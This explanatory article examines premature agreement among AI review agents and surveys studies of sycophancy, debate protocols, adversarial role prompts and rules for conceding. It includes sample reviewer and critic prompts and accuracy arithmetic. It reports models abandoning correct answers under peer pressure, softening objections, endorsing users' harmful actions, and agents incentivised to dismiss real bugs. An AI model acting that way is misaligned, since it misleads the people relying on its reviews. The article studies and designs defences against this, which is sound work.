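# Adversarial role prompts as a counterweight to premature agreement in multi-agent AI review

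## Premature agreement among AI reviewers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models further trained to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that a developer has given a role, instructions and perhaps some tools, such as a way to run code, so that it can act as one participant in a larger system. The instructions usually sit in a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the rest of the conversation. Several agents can run on the same model and differ only in their system prompts.

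Developers use groups of agents to review work, above all computer code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes one such product. When a programmer proposes a change to a program, a team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, checks the candidates to filter out false ones, and ranks the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. Anthropic runs the system on nearly every change to its own code, and the share of changes that get substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. (That is a count of comments, which need not all point to real faults.)

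A second agent's approval adds information only if that agent could have withheld it. Premature agreement is agreement that a group reaches before anyone has answered the objections with evidence. The verdict may still be right, but nobody has checked it. Designers try to offset the pull towards agreement with counterweights, which are instructions or arrangements that encourage disagreement. A common one is the adversarial role prompt, which tells an agent to find fault or oppose the current view.

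### How agents debate

Much of the research on agreement among agents uses a procedure called multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The form that many experiments copy dates from 2023 and goes by the name Society of Minds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set it out as follows:

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone, with its reasoning.
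2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own last answer and those of all the other agents, and writes an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds (two, in their experiments).
4. The answer that most agents give in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In symbols, agent $i$'s response in round $t$ is a sample from its model $l_i$:

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P(q,\ o_i^t,\ g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

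Here $P$ is the debate prompt, $q$ the question, $o_i^t$ the other agents' responses from the previous round, and $g_i^{t-1}$ the agent's own. The formula doesn't include test results or source documents, so the only new input in each round is what the other agents wrote.

The wording of the prompts also favors revision. In their debate prompt, Wynn and colleagues presented the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer. Their system prompt described a helpful assistant. They told each agent to examine all the solutions but gave no guidance on when to keep an answer. In their experiments, agents often switched from correct answers to incorrect ones after reading their peers' responses. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) attributes part of the problem to giving every agent the same pool of answers without assigning any agent to find the error in a particular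 peer's response. Agents can then discard sound reasoning when they revise, and leave a faulty argument without a specific objection.

Other designs add a judge, an agent that reads the debate and decides. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents in both designs as excessive agreement with another agent that puts harmony ahead of the assigned job. A debater shows it by giving up a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one, and a judge shows it by echoing confident or polished phrasing without reasoning independently. They use the term "disagreement collapse" for debates in which at least one agent starts out right, the agents disagree, and the group fails to agree unanimously on the correct answer. The term is broader than premature agreement because it includes debates that end with the agents still split.

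### Sycophancy towards users

The term "sycophancy" comes from research on assistants talking to people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026, *Science*) defines it as a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. In review, the harmful part is agreement at the expense of accuracy, whether with a person or another model.

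Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. Another used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including lies and a forged signature, and the models endorsed 47% of the actions. The researchers then tested sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies on 2,405 participants. Participants rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer who optimizes for user satisfaction has a reason to leave the behaviour in place.

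These figures concern personal conduct, where right and wrong are largely a matter of opinion. A model that sides with a Reddit poster would not necessarily accept a faulty calculation. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) is closer to a review task. It tests models on statics, the branch of engineering that deals with forces in structures at rest. A model receives a student's correct solution, along with the student's insistence that it is wrong, and has to judge whether it is correct. Overall, the proprietary models rejected 12.4% of the correct solutions to problems that the same model had solved, with rates ranging from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the reviewing model, and the best current models show little of it on this task. A few of the rejections may also be mistakes that the model would have made without any pushback.

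### Where the tendency comes from

The usual explanation is training on human ratings. After pretraining a model on raw text and doing supervised fine-tuning on example answers, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer. They train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer to hear their own views repeated, agreeing with them earns a higher score.

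Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave this account its best-known evidence. They labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset with 23 features and fitted a statistical model to the human choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, although the data rewarded truthfulness too. They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an assistant of that year, on users' misconceptions. It favoured a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation it usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still won 45% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) builds on the same mechanism and proposes a change to training that would stop agreement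 with the user's stance from rising at this stage. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on ratings.)

Recent work weakens the explanation that preference training causes sycophancy, but does not rule it out. Sharma and colleagues had themselves noticed that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at every major training stage of three open model families, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the models already had at least 92% of their later score when it started. The preference data also look less one-sided on inspection. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the answers people prefer are somewhat more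 validating on average, but the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Deference to a claim in the prompt, such as a line stating that a professor favours option B, appeared in every model fresh from pretraining. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent at that point but appeared in every checkpoint after further training.

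The second result seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, whose pretrained-only models abandoned correct answers under rebuttal more often than the fine-tuned versions did. The most likely reason is that the studies used different kinds of pushback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that pretrained models resist an objection that gives no reason or alternative answer. The rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' study escalated to justifications and citations, which gave the models many claims to defer to.

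A message from another agent can trigger both behaviours, because it places a claim in the prompt and often challenges an answer the recipient has already given. In the study by Yao, Parihar and colleagues, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones when an objection named an alternative answer. A reviewer's initial certainty therefore offers little protection against an author who states a different view.

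### Changes of answer that look alike

An agent whose logged answer changes after a peer's message may have responded to evidence in the message or yielded to a confident assertion. The message may also have had no effect, since language models often answer differently when asked the same question twice.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the last possibility directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered these again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers with reasoning. When asked again alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the changes made after seeing peers' answers, 55% were cases where the same copy also changed its answer when alone,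 though not always to the same one. Attributing all of those changes to social pressure would therefore greatly overstate its effect. The rate varies by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark, and choosing questions that had produced disagreement was bound to raise it.

Hao and colleagues also distinguish harmful adoption, in which an agent gives up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, from beneficial adoption, in which it gives up a wrong answer for a peer's correct one. A counterweight should prevent harmful adoption without affecting beneficial adoption, and designers cannot check whether it does by only counting changed answers.

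The effect of pressure has to be measured against its own baseline. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, while an explicit false counterclaim changed 15 to 34%. The difference roughly indicates how much the false claim added. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) used a stricter control across eleven frontier models, replaying each conversation with only the line of pushback deleted. On moral questions, the models that shifted most when a user asserted the opposite verdict were generally not the ones that shifted most when a user merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38 percentage points under a fairly confident contrary opinion and by 5 under a mild challenge. Peers in a review normally state verdicts, so a model that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?"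 may still change it when a peer disagrees.

Someone has to read a message to tell whether it offers evidence or applies pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test built on ten-turn conversations, scores a model's response to each with a separate rule. A model fails if it abandons a supported position because of insistence, distress or an appeal to status. It also fails if it keeps that position when new facts or reasoning warrant a change.

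### A bug that disappears

In a hypothetical review, the program being checked displays customer orders ten to a page. It calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of orders by ten and rounding down, so a customer with 95 orders gets nine pages and never sees the last five orders.

1. **The reviewer reads the code and finds the fault.** A counterweight can already act here, through what the reviewer sees first. If the author's covering note says that the change is tested and ready, the reviewer begins with a claim in its prompt. The designer can hold the note back until the reviewer has recorded a view.
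2. **The reviewer writes its comment.** Its working notes describe a bug that hides orders. The comment it posts mentions a possible edge case that the author may have intended. This is pre-conceding: softening or dropping an objection before anyone has answered it. An adversarial role prompt, or a rule on how to word objections, could act at this point.
3. **The author replies.** The rounding is deliberate, according to the reply, and another part of the program takes care of the remainder. No such code exists. The reply names no file and includes no test, and the system could refuse to pass it on until it does.
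4. **The reviewer withdraws the objection and thanks the author for the clarification.** It has swapped a correct judgement for a wrong one, which is harmful adoption. A concession rule, which states what an agent must see before it may withdraw an objection, could act here by demanding the relevant line of code or the output for 95 orders.
5. **The log records an approval and no open objections.** Anyone who reads it later finds two agents in agreement. A critic, an agent that judges the reviewer's judgement, could still compare the withdrawal with the evidence behind it, provided the log has kept the original comment.

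If the other code did exist and added the missing page, and the author quoted the line, the reviewer would be right to withdraw the objection. An instruction never to back down would then leave a false alarm in the review. The final log entry is the same in both versions. To find out whether the author's reply made any difference, the designer would have to rerun the reviewer without that reply, preferably several times, and count how often the objection disappears anyway.

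## How roles, separation and rules on conceding are written

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Society of Minds procedure and its debate prompt, which gives agents their peers' answers as "additional advice" with an instruction to update their own. Many later experiments reuse this prompt with small changes.

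Advice normally comes from someone better informed, but a peer's answer is a claim that may be false. Asking for an update implies that the answer should change, so an agent that repeats its first answer can seem not to have done the task. In the page-count example, a reviewer given this prompt would read the author's unsupported reply as advice about the reviewer's comment.

This wording made agents more stubborn than the other one Du and colleagues tried, which began "Based off the opinion of other agents" and led to shorter debates and worse final answers. Yao, Shang and colleagues later asked for "your answer" instead of an updated one, which removes one of the two nudges. But they kept the other, "additional advice", and limited each explanation to 100 words, which leaves a dissenting agent little room to show where a peer went wrong.

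A more neutral request might read: "Here are other answers to the question. Any answer, including yours, may be wrong. Change yours only if you can point to the step that was wrong." The last sentence is a small concession rule. More complete counterweights also change the agent's role, what it sees before it forms a view, and how the discussion ends.

### Four kinds of role

A neutral reviewer decides whether the work is correct and may answer either way. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a system in which a main agent writes code, a reviewer assesses it and a critic checks the review. The reviewer plays a senior software engineer who looks for bugs, logic errors and missing edge cases in a diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. One instruction reads: "If the diff looks correct, say so." The role gives the agent no reason to invent faults, but it does nothing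 to offset a persuasive note from the code's author.

*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) pairs an advocate with a skeptic to score school essays. For each trait in the grading scheme, the advocate presents only the essay's strengths and the skeptic only its weaknesses. Neither may give a score, and a third agent reads both arguments and decides. The skeptic prompt in *MADRAG* (2026), another essay grader, includes the line "Do not mention positive aspects."

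That line addresses step 2 of the bug example, where the reviewer softens its comment before anyone has replied. Reviewers often soften a comment with a compliment or a balancing remark, and the skeptic is not allowed to write either. The drawback is that neither skeptic prompt covers an essay with no weaknesses on the trait in question, so the judge has to work out which complaints matter. *CourtEval* uses a similar pair to test a score. A critic challenges the score as a prosecutor would, a defender argues for it, and the grader then scores the work again.

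A devil's advocate opposes the current verdict, favorable or not, whereas a skeptic looks for errors in the text. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) uses a devil's advocate to evaluate machine-written summaries and dialogue. A Scorer gives a mark, a Critic attacks it, and a Commander passes messages between them. The Critic's instructions end with "Try to criticize the score as much as possible." Because its target is the score, the Critic sometimes has to defend the text. In one example, the Scorer gave a summary the lowest mark for fluency because of uncapitalized names and a stray space. The Critic argued that this was too harsh, and human raters had given the summary the top mark.

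Even this devil's advocate is allowed to agree. It first assesses whether the score is accurate, and it can end the exchange by writing "NO ISSUE". *InspireDebate* (2025) instead requires disagreement from the start, giving both sides of the debate a prompt that begins "You disagree with my viewpoints. Refute me". An agent that follows the prompt can't give in to a bad argument, as the reviewer does in step 4, but it also can't accept a good one.

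Small changes in wording can shift a role in ways its label doesn't show. Kim and colleagues wrote critics of several strengths, and their "moderately negative" prompt tells the agent to "Assess leniently the scores". The supposedly weaker prompt lets the agent stop only if it finds the score "absolutely acceptable", which sounds stricter. Yao, Shang and colleagues wrote a longer scale of eight prompts, from a debater that puts accuracy first to one that aims to please. Anyone comparing roles across studies should therefore read the prompts as well as their names.

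A refuter takes one stated claim and tries to prove it false. If it makes a serious attempt and fails, that is some evidence for the claim. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, suggests having "a fresh model try to refute the result" before accepting finished work. Much depends on whose claim the refuter attacks:

- shipshitdev's *adversarial-review*, a set of instructions that developers can load into a coding agent, aims at the author. The reviewer's job is to "break confidence in the plan, not to validate it", and it assumes that the plan can fail until evidence shows otherwise.
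- skills.sh's *adversarial review* aims at the reviewer. A Bug Finder reports as many bugs as it can, an Adversary tries to disprove each one, and a Referee decides.

The first arrangement should catch more bugs, and the second should remove more false alarms. The second also carries the risk described in step 4, because an agent rewarded for disproving bugs has an incentive to dismiss real ones.

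| Role | Task | With the page-count code | Can it end without an objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer | Decide whether the work is correct | Works out the page count, then approves or objects | Yes |
| Skeptic | List weaknesses | Reports the missing page, probably with some lesser complaints | Not under the essay prompts |
| Devil's advocate | Oppose the current verdict | Attacks an approval, but defends the code against a rejection | Depends on the wording |
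| Refuter | Prove one claim false | Takes the claim that customers can see every order and tries 95 orders | Yes, if the attempt fails |

### Keeping the agents apart

Even an agent with a well-written role may have read the case for approval before it starts its review. Course slides on directing several agents, from the University of Texas at Austin, compare two ways to ask for a review. In one, the user asks the agent that just wrote the code, "Did you miss anything?" The earlier choices are still in the conversation, and the slides comment that "agreement is the easy continuation". In the other, the user opens a new conversation containing only the saved change and the review instructions. According to the slides, this helps because the reviewer has no earlier approval to defend, not because the model is any smarter. Leaving out the earlier conversation also blocks step 1 of the bug example,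 where the author tells the reviewer in a covering note that the change is ready.

Designers disagree about how much else to withhold. Anthropic describes a reviewer that sees only the diff and the criteria. Qiu and Gill also give every reviewer and critic the project documents and related code, and list sending the diff alone as a common mistake. For the page-count bug, it is better to share this context and withhold only the author's argument, because a reviewer that sees only the diff cannot check whether another part of the program adds the missing page and has to take the author's word.

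*Models should verify each other*, another set of slides from UT Austin, uses a model from a different company as the reviewer. Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's code. Starting a new conversation with the same model removes the author's account of the code but keeps any blind spots the model has.

Reviewers can also be separated from one another. Qiu and Gill compared their system with MARS (Multi-Agent Review System), an earlier design in which three reviewers work in parallel and never see one another's verdicts, so none can copy another. Their version of the MARS prompt also tells each reviewer to form "an independent understanding" of a correct program before reading the candidate. But the request and the candidate arrive in the same message, so the model has both before it starts writing. To enforce the order, a designer has to send the request alone, wait for an answer,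 and only then send the program. *MADRAG* controls the order of information in another way, by giving scored sample essays only to the judge so that the debaters do not anchor on them.

Hiding authorship is meant to reduce deference to status, which can affect both the first reading and the reply to an objection. *Adversarial Review* describes the material to its critic as "a fellow engineer's code review", which suggests a competent colleague. The MARS prompt labels the reviews more plainly, as coming from Reviewer 1, Reviewer 2 and Reviewer 3. Numbers hide a name or rank, but an author can still reveal itself by explaining why it wrote the function that way. Hiding authorship properly requires removing such remarks or passing on only the evidence.

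The work under review should not change during the discussion. In *Adversarial Review*, the reviewer and critic exchange only text, and the main agent edits the code after they finish. UT Austin has the system save a copy of the change for each round and gives the reviewer read-only access. If the author could edit the page-count line while the reviewer was defending its comment, the log in step 5 would be hard to interpret, because a missing objection might mean that the author had fixed the bug, that the reviewer had backed down, or that the line had moved.

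### Rules for objecting and conceding

An agent needs a way to report that it found nothing. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some, even in sound work, because that was its assignment, and that acting on every finding leads to needless code. It recommends asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. The threshold for a clean verdict also matters. In a more elaborate version of their prompt, Kim and colleagues let the Critic write "NO ISSUES" only when it was "absolutely sure" that the score was objective and accurate, so a cautious model might almost never write it.

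Rules against pre-conceding govern how an objection is worded. In a revised reviewer prompt, Qiu and Gill wrote that the reviewer should "NOT consolidate, drop, or rephrase legitimate findings" merely because the two agents are about to agree. A required format can also limit softening. In UT Austin's example, each finding has a location, a description of the failure and a required action. Having to describe the failure leaves the reviewer less room to write about a possible edge case. UT Austin also asks for a severity (blocker, improve or nit), which gives the reviewer another way to soften a finding, since they can describe the missing page accurately and still call it a nit.

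The author should bear a burden of proof when replying. UT Austin's author must answer every numbered finding exactly once, or the response is invalid. It can change the work, push back, investigate or acknowledge a minor point. Pushing back requires evidence that the reviewer can check in the next round. In the slides' example, a reviewer asks for a missing test, and the author points to an existing one and explains that it fails on the old code, which shows that it detects the fault. The unsupported reply in step 3 of the page-count example would not meet that standard.

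The last thing a rule can govern is when a reviewer withdraws a finding. Under Qiu and Gill's revised prompt, used with a critic that chooses among three verdicts, the reviewer must not "capitulate to APPROVE" just because the critic has called a finding speculative. The reviewer must cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes the bug and drop the finding, so a doubtful finding stands until someone refutes it. In their critic prompt's version of this duty, the reviewer should support the finding with evidence "or drop it", which means a doubtful finding is dropped unless someone proves it.

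That difference determines the outcome when neither side can produce the relevant code, a case the reviewer's instructions do not cover. A third status, such as "unresolved", would avoid forcing a guess. The prompt also requires the reviewer to cite code in the diff, which is a problem for this bug. If an unchanged file added the missing page, the reviewer would not be allowed to cite the evidence that should end the objection.

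### Who decides, and when discussion stops

One agent can have the power to end a discussion while another decides its result. In *DEBATE*, the exchange stops when the Critic writes "NO ISSUE" or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. In both cases the Scorer's latest mark stands, so a Scorer can keep its mark by refusing to change it until the rounds run out. Kim and colleagues tested an optional remedy, a tie-breaker that reads the log and takes a side if the Scorer and Critic still disagree.

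A judge who took no part in the argument has no earlier position to defend, but can still side with the majority or favor confident reviewers. The MARS prompt addresses both problems with the instruction "Do NOT count votes" and a warning that a reviewer "can be confidently wrong". The judge's options also matter. Yao, Shang and colleagues required their judge to select one debater's answer, which leaves no correct choice when every debater is wrong.

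If discussion ends as soon as the agents agree, conceding is the quickest way to finish. Qiu and Gill partly remove that shortcut with a first-pass rule, which accepts a change only if the reviewer finds no flaw on its first reading and the critic agrees at once. After any back-and-forth, the main agent revises the work and a new review begins. An objection withdrawn in step 4 therefore cannot lead straight to approval, and the next reviewer has another chance to notice the missing page. However, even if the reviewer was right to withdraw a mistaken objection, the main agent still has to go through another round with no listed fault to fix, and it may change code that was already right.

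Every loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds. Qiu and Gill allowed five exchanges between reviewer and critic in their experiments, but their instructions for general use allow seven before the agents must turn to the user. Yao, Shang and colleagues recommend only two or three rounds of debate, because sycophancy grew in later rounds. UT Austin notes that "the cap does not certify", meaning that reaching the limit does not show that the work is sound, and has the agents tell a person exactly where they still disagree.

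### A model reviewer and a model critic

The two prompts below combine these elements. They are illustrations, and nobody has tested their exact wording. The reviewer's prompt comes first:

```
1. Review a proposed change to a program. Decide whether it does what
   the request asks. You are neither for nor against the change.
2. You will first see only the request. Write down the correct result
   for one ordinary input and one awkward input. You will then see the
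   change.
3. You may read and run the whole program, but you may not edit it.
   Nobody will edit it while you work.
4. Report only faults that give a wrong result or miss the request.
   For each, give a number, the file and line, an input that triggers
   the fault, the result you expect and the result the code gives.
5. State each fault as strongly as your evidence supports. Do not make
   excuses for the code. If you could not confirm a fault, mark it
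   UNCONFIRMED and write down what would settle it.
6. If you find no such fault, write NO FAULT FOUND and list what you
   checked. That is a complete review.
7. If you receive a reply, open every file it cites. Withdraw a fault
   only if a line of code or a test output shows that the program
   handles the triggering input correctly, or if the request shows
   that it need not. Quote the evidence beside the withdrawal.
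8. Confidence, seniority, courtesy and repetition are not evidence.
9. Mark each fault STANDS, WITHDRAWN or UNRESOLVED. Never delete or
   reword the original entry.
```

Line 1 sets a neutral role because the later rules are what make the reviewer resist premature agreement. Line 2 makes the reviewer commit to what the correct results are before it sees the code, which works only if the system sends two separate messages. Line 3 freezes the program and gives the reviewer enough access to check a claim about another file. The fields in line 4 leave little room for vagueness, and the limit to real faults excludes matters of taste.

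Line 5 forbids conceding in advance but lets the reviewer admit doubt, which a plain ban on hedging would not. Line 6 allows a clean verdict but requires the reviewer to list the checks behind it, so that the reviewer can't use one to skip the work. Line 7 sets the rule for conceding and covers cases where the reviewer misread the request. Line 8 lists the kinds of pressure a reply may contain. Line 9 preserves the first version and adds a status for cases neither side can settle.

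The critic's prompt gives it a refuter's task first, and then has it audit the concessions:

```
1. Check a review of a proposed change. You do not know who wrote the
   change or the review. You have no duty to agree with either.
2. You will first see the request, the change and the original review.
   You may read and run the program, but you may not edit it.
3. Try to prove each reported fault false by running its triggering
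   input. Write CONFIRMED, REFUTED or NOT SHOWN, and include the
   output or the line of code.
4. Look for faults that the review missed. Report them with the same
   details.
5. You will then see the replies and the final review. For each
   WITHDRAWN fault, check that the quoted evidence exists and covers
   the triggering input. If it does not, write REINSTATE.
6. If a fault has become milder without new evidence, restore the
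   first wording.
7. If the review is right, write REVIEW HOLDS. Do not invent an
   objection.
8. You do not approve the change. If a fault is still open after two
   replies, write ESCALATE and describe the disagreement in two
   sentences for the person who decides.
```

Line 1 hides authorship and avoids calling the reviewer a colleague. Line 2 withholds the author's replies until the critic has run its own tests, and line 3 makes those tests an attempt at refutation, which should catch false alarms. Line 4 covers faults the reviewer missed. Line 5 checks the reason for each withdrawal, and line 6 checks for objections that disappeared without being withdrawn. Line 7 gives the critic a verdict to use when it finds no faults. Line 8 leaves the decision to a person and sets the limit.

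With these prompts, the page-count review starts with the request to show orders ten to a page. The reviewer writes that 40 orders need four pages and 95 need ten. The system has held back the covering note. When the change arrives, the reviewer runs it and fills in the fields with 95 orders, ten pages expected and nine returned. Even if it adds that the author may have intended this, both page counts stay in the entry. The critic could not have restored stronger wording that existed only in the reviewer's working notes, so the fields have to record the mismatch in the first draft.

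The author replies that the rounding is deliberate and that other code handles the remainder, but cites nothing, so the fault stands. If the author then names a file and the reviewer finds only the code that draws the page buttons in it, the fault still stands. If the reviewer backs down anyway, it has no evidence to quote beside the withdrawal, so the critic reinstates the fault. A person who opens the log sees the original entry, the failed withdrawal and the test with 95 orders.

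Much of this depends on the models following instructions, which they sometimes fail to do. Anthropic's guide distinguishes instructions, which are advisory, from hooks, which are scripts that run every time. A developer can move several of the rules above into such scripts, so that software withholds the covering note, locks the files, counts the replies and rejects any reply that cites no file or output. A model or a person must still judge whether a cited line answers the objection.

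In the other version, the extra code exists. The author quotes the line that adds a page when there is a remainder, and includes a run in which 95 orders produce ten pages. The reviewer opens the file, repeats the run, and withdraws the fault, attaching the output. The critic confirms that the evidence covers 95 orders. It might also try 90, because code that always added a page would show a customer with 90 orders an empty tenth page.

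## What theory and studies of human groups predict

An instruction to hold firm makes a reviewer more likely to keep its mistakes as well as its correct findings. Whether it raises accuracy depends on how often the reviewer was initially right and how well the instruction separates good reasons for changing an answer from bad ones.

### The arithmetic of holding firm

Suppose that a share $p$ of the agents in a group start with the correct answer and then read what the others wrote. Harmful adoption makes a share $h$ of the correct agents wrong, and beneficial adoption makes a share $b$ of the incorrect agents right. After the discussion, the share of correct agents is

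$$A = p - ph + (1-p)b$$

Now add a counterweight that prevents a share $s_h$ of the harmful changes and a share $s_b$ of the beneficial ones. The group keeps $s_h\,p\,h$ correct answers that it would have lost, and misses $s_b(1-p)b$ corrections that it would have made. Accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = s_h\,p\,h - s_b\,(1-p)\,b$$

The table works this out for $h = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, which are illustrative rates.

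| Correct at the start | Harmful changes prevented | Beneficial changes prevented | Correct after discussion alone | Correct with the counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 55% | 58% |
| 70% | 60% | 20% | 65% | 71.6% |

An instruction that blocks half of all changes raises accuracy by 2.5 points when 70% of the agents start out right, but lowers it by 2.5 points when only 50% do. The weaker group has more wrong answers to correct, so blocking corrections hurts it more. An instruction that prevents 60% of harmful changes and only 20% of beneficial ones helps both groups.

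When a counterweight blocks both kinds of change equally, so that $s_h = s_b = s$, the formula reduces to $\Delta = s(p - A)$. Such a counterweight can only move accuracy back toward its level before the discussion, and it moves it all the way back only when stubbornness is complete. If the discussion was lowering accuracy, the designer could have avoided the harm with less computation by leaving the discussion out. If it was helping, the counterweight removes some of the benefit.

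To beat both options, a counterweight needs selectivity, which means preventing harmful adoption more strongly than beneficial adoption. It raises accuracy over plain discussion when

$$\frac{s_h}{s_b} > \frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,h}$$

With the rates above, the ratio has to exceed 1.5 for the group that starts at 50% and about 0.64 for the group that starts at 70%. So a designer who doesn't know how good the agents are on a task can't know whether a plain "do not back down" instruction will help.

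Requiring evidence before a reviewer concedes prevents mistaken concessions more than correct ones, to the extent that true claims are easier to support than false ones. In the page-count example, requiring the relevant line of code prevents only the mistaken withdrawal. The rule should work less well where neither side can produce much evidence, as when reviewers disagree about whether a research paper is original.

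The formula leaves several things out. $h$ and $b$ depend on the mix of answers, because a correct agent is under more pressure to switch when the agents around it are wrong. Measured rates also include changes that an agent would have made without reading the others' answers. The formula counts agents rather than group decisions, but a single switch can reverse a three-to-two vote and can't change the result of a unanimous one. It also treats all errors as equally serious, and a team that fears missed bugs more than false alarms might reasonably accept a counterweight that lowers overall accuracy.

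### Why debate among similar agents may change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, gains and losses in accuracy cancel out on average in a debate among similar agents. In its model, each agent keeps points for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the points. An agent with three points for the correct answer and two for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. After each round, each agent adds one point for every answer it has read, including its own.

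Let $S$ be the total points in the tally, $p_{t-1}$ the agent's current chance of being right, and $c$ the number of correct answers among the $N$ that it reads. Its new chance of being right is

$$p_t = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + c}{S + N}$$

The key condition is that the agents it reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. The expected number of correct answers is then $N p_{t-1}$, which gives

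$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + N\,p_{t-1}}{S + N} = p_{t-1}$$

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. If five agents each hold the tally of three to two, they should give three correct answers and two wrong ones on average, which makes the new tally six to four, still 60%. In any one debate, though, each agent's chance of being right can rise to 80% if all five answer correctly, or fall to 40% if only one does.

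Because the agents all add the same answers to their tallies, their accuracy rises or falls together. This hurts any later vote, since voting relies on independent mistakes cancelling out. In the five-agent example with two possible answers, a majority vote on the first answers is right 68% of the time. One round of debate lowers this slightly, to 67%, and leaves each agent's average accuracy unchanged at 60%.

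The theorem has a direct consequence for counterweights. If debate leaves accuracy unchanged, the correct answers lost must equal the correct answers gained, so $ph = (1-p)b$, and the formula for a counterweight becomes

$$\Delta = (s_h - s_b)\,p\,h$$

Uniform stubbornness then has no effect on average accuracy. In the tally model, if every agent counts each answer it reads as half a point, the agents converge more slowly but the expected share of correct points stays the same. Any selectivity, however, raises average accuracy.

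Choi and colleagues also ran debates on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small open model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote on the first answers averaged 76.9% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Three copies of GPT-4 did about equally well with voting and debate on four of the question sets. The comparison depends on how software extracts the final answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, debate beat voting by 75% to 67% with an extraction method from earlier work. When the agents had to state their answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

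The evidence that accuracy stays flat from round to round is mixed. The Qwen agents' accuracy barely changed on questions about everyday situations, but on formal logic it fell from 49% in round 1 to 40% in round 5. On arithmetic, the same model scored 81% working alone but the agents scored only 54% in round 1, so much of the loss may have come with the first exchange. In a more direct test, the researchers replayed the next round of a logic debate five times, and the agents' average accuracy before and after never differed by more than 2.3 points. For these models, it seems a reasonable first approximation that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged, though on some tasks debate lowered it.

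### What breaks the neutral result

The proof depends on symmetry between the agents. Choi and colleagues give a counterexample with three agents in a line, where only the middle one reads both of the others. If all three start undecided between two answers and only the first agent gives the correct one, their chances of being right become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's chance no longer matches the average for the agents it reads, so the proof fails from the next round on. A review with an author, a reviewer and a critic, each seeing different material, is much less symmetric than this example. Without the guarantee of neutrality, accuracy can drift up or down.

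Mixing different models breaks the symmetry between individuals, but the group as a whole can stay neutral. If every agent reads every other and all their tallies are the same size, the stronger agents pull the weaker ones up by as much as the weaker ones drag them down. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, come to a similar conclusion about starting a debate with a more varied set of answers. Variety makes it more likely that somebody begins with the correct answer, but leaves the updating neutral. (Their proof that this improves the outcome assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often, which is plausible but does much of the work.)

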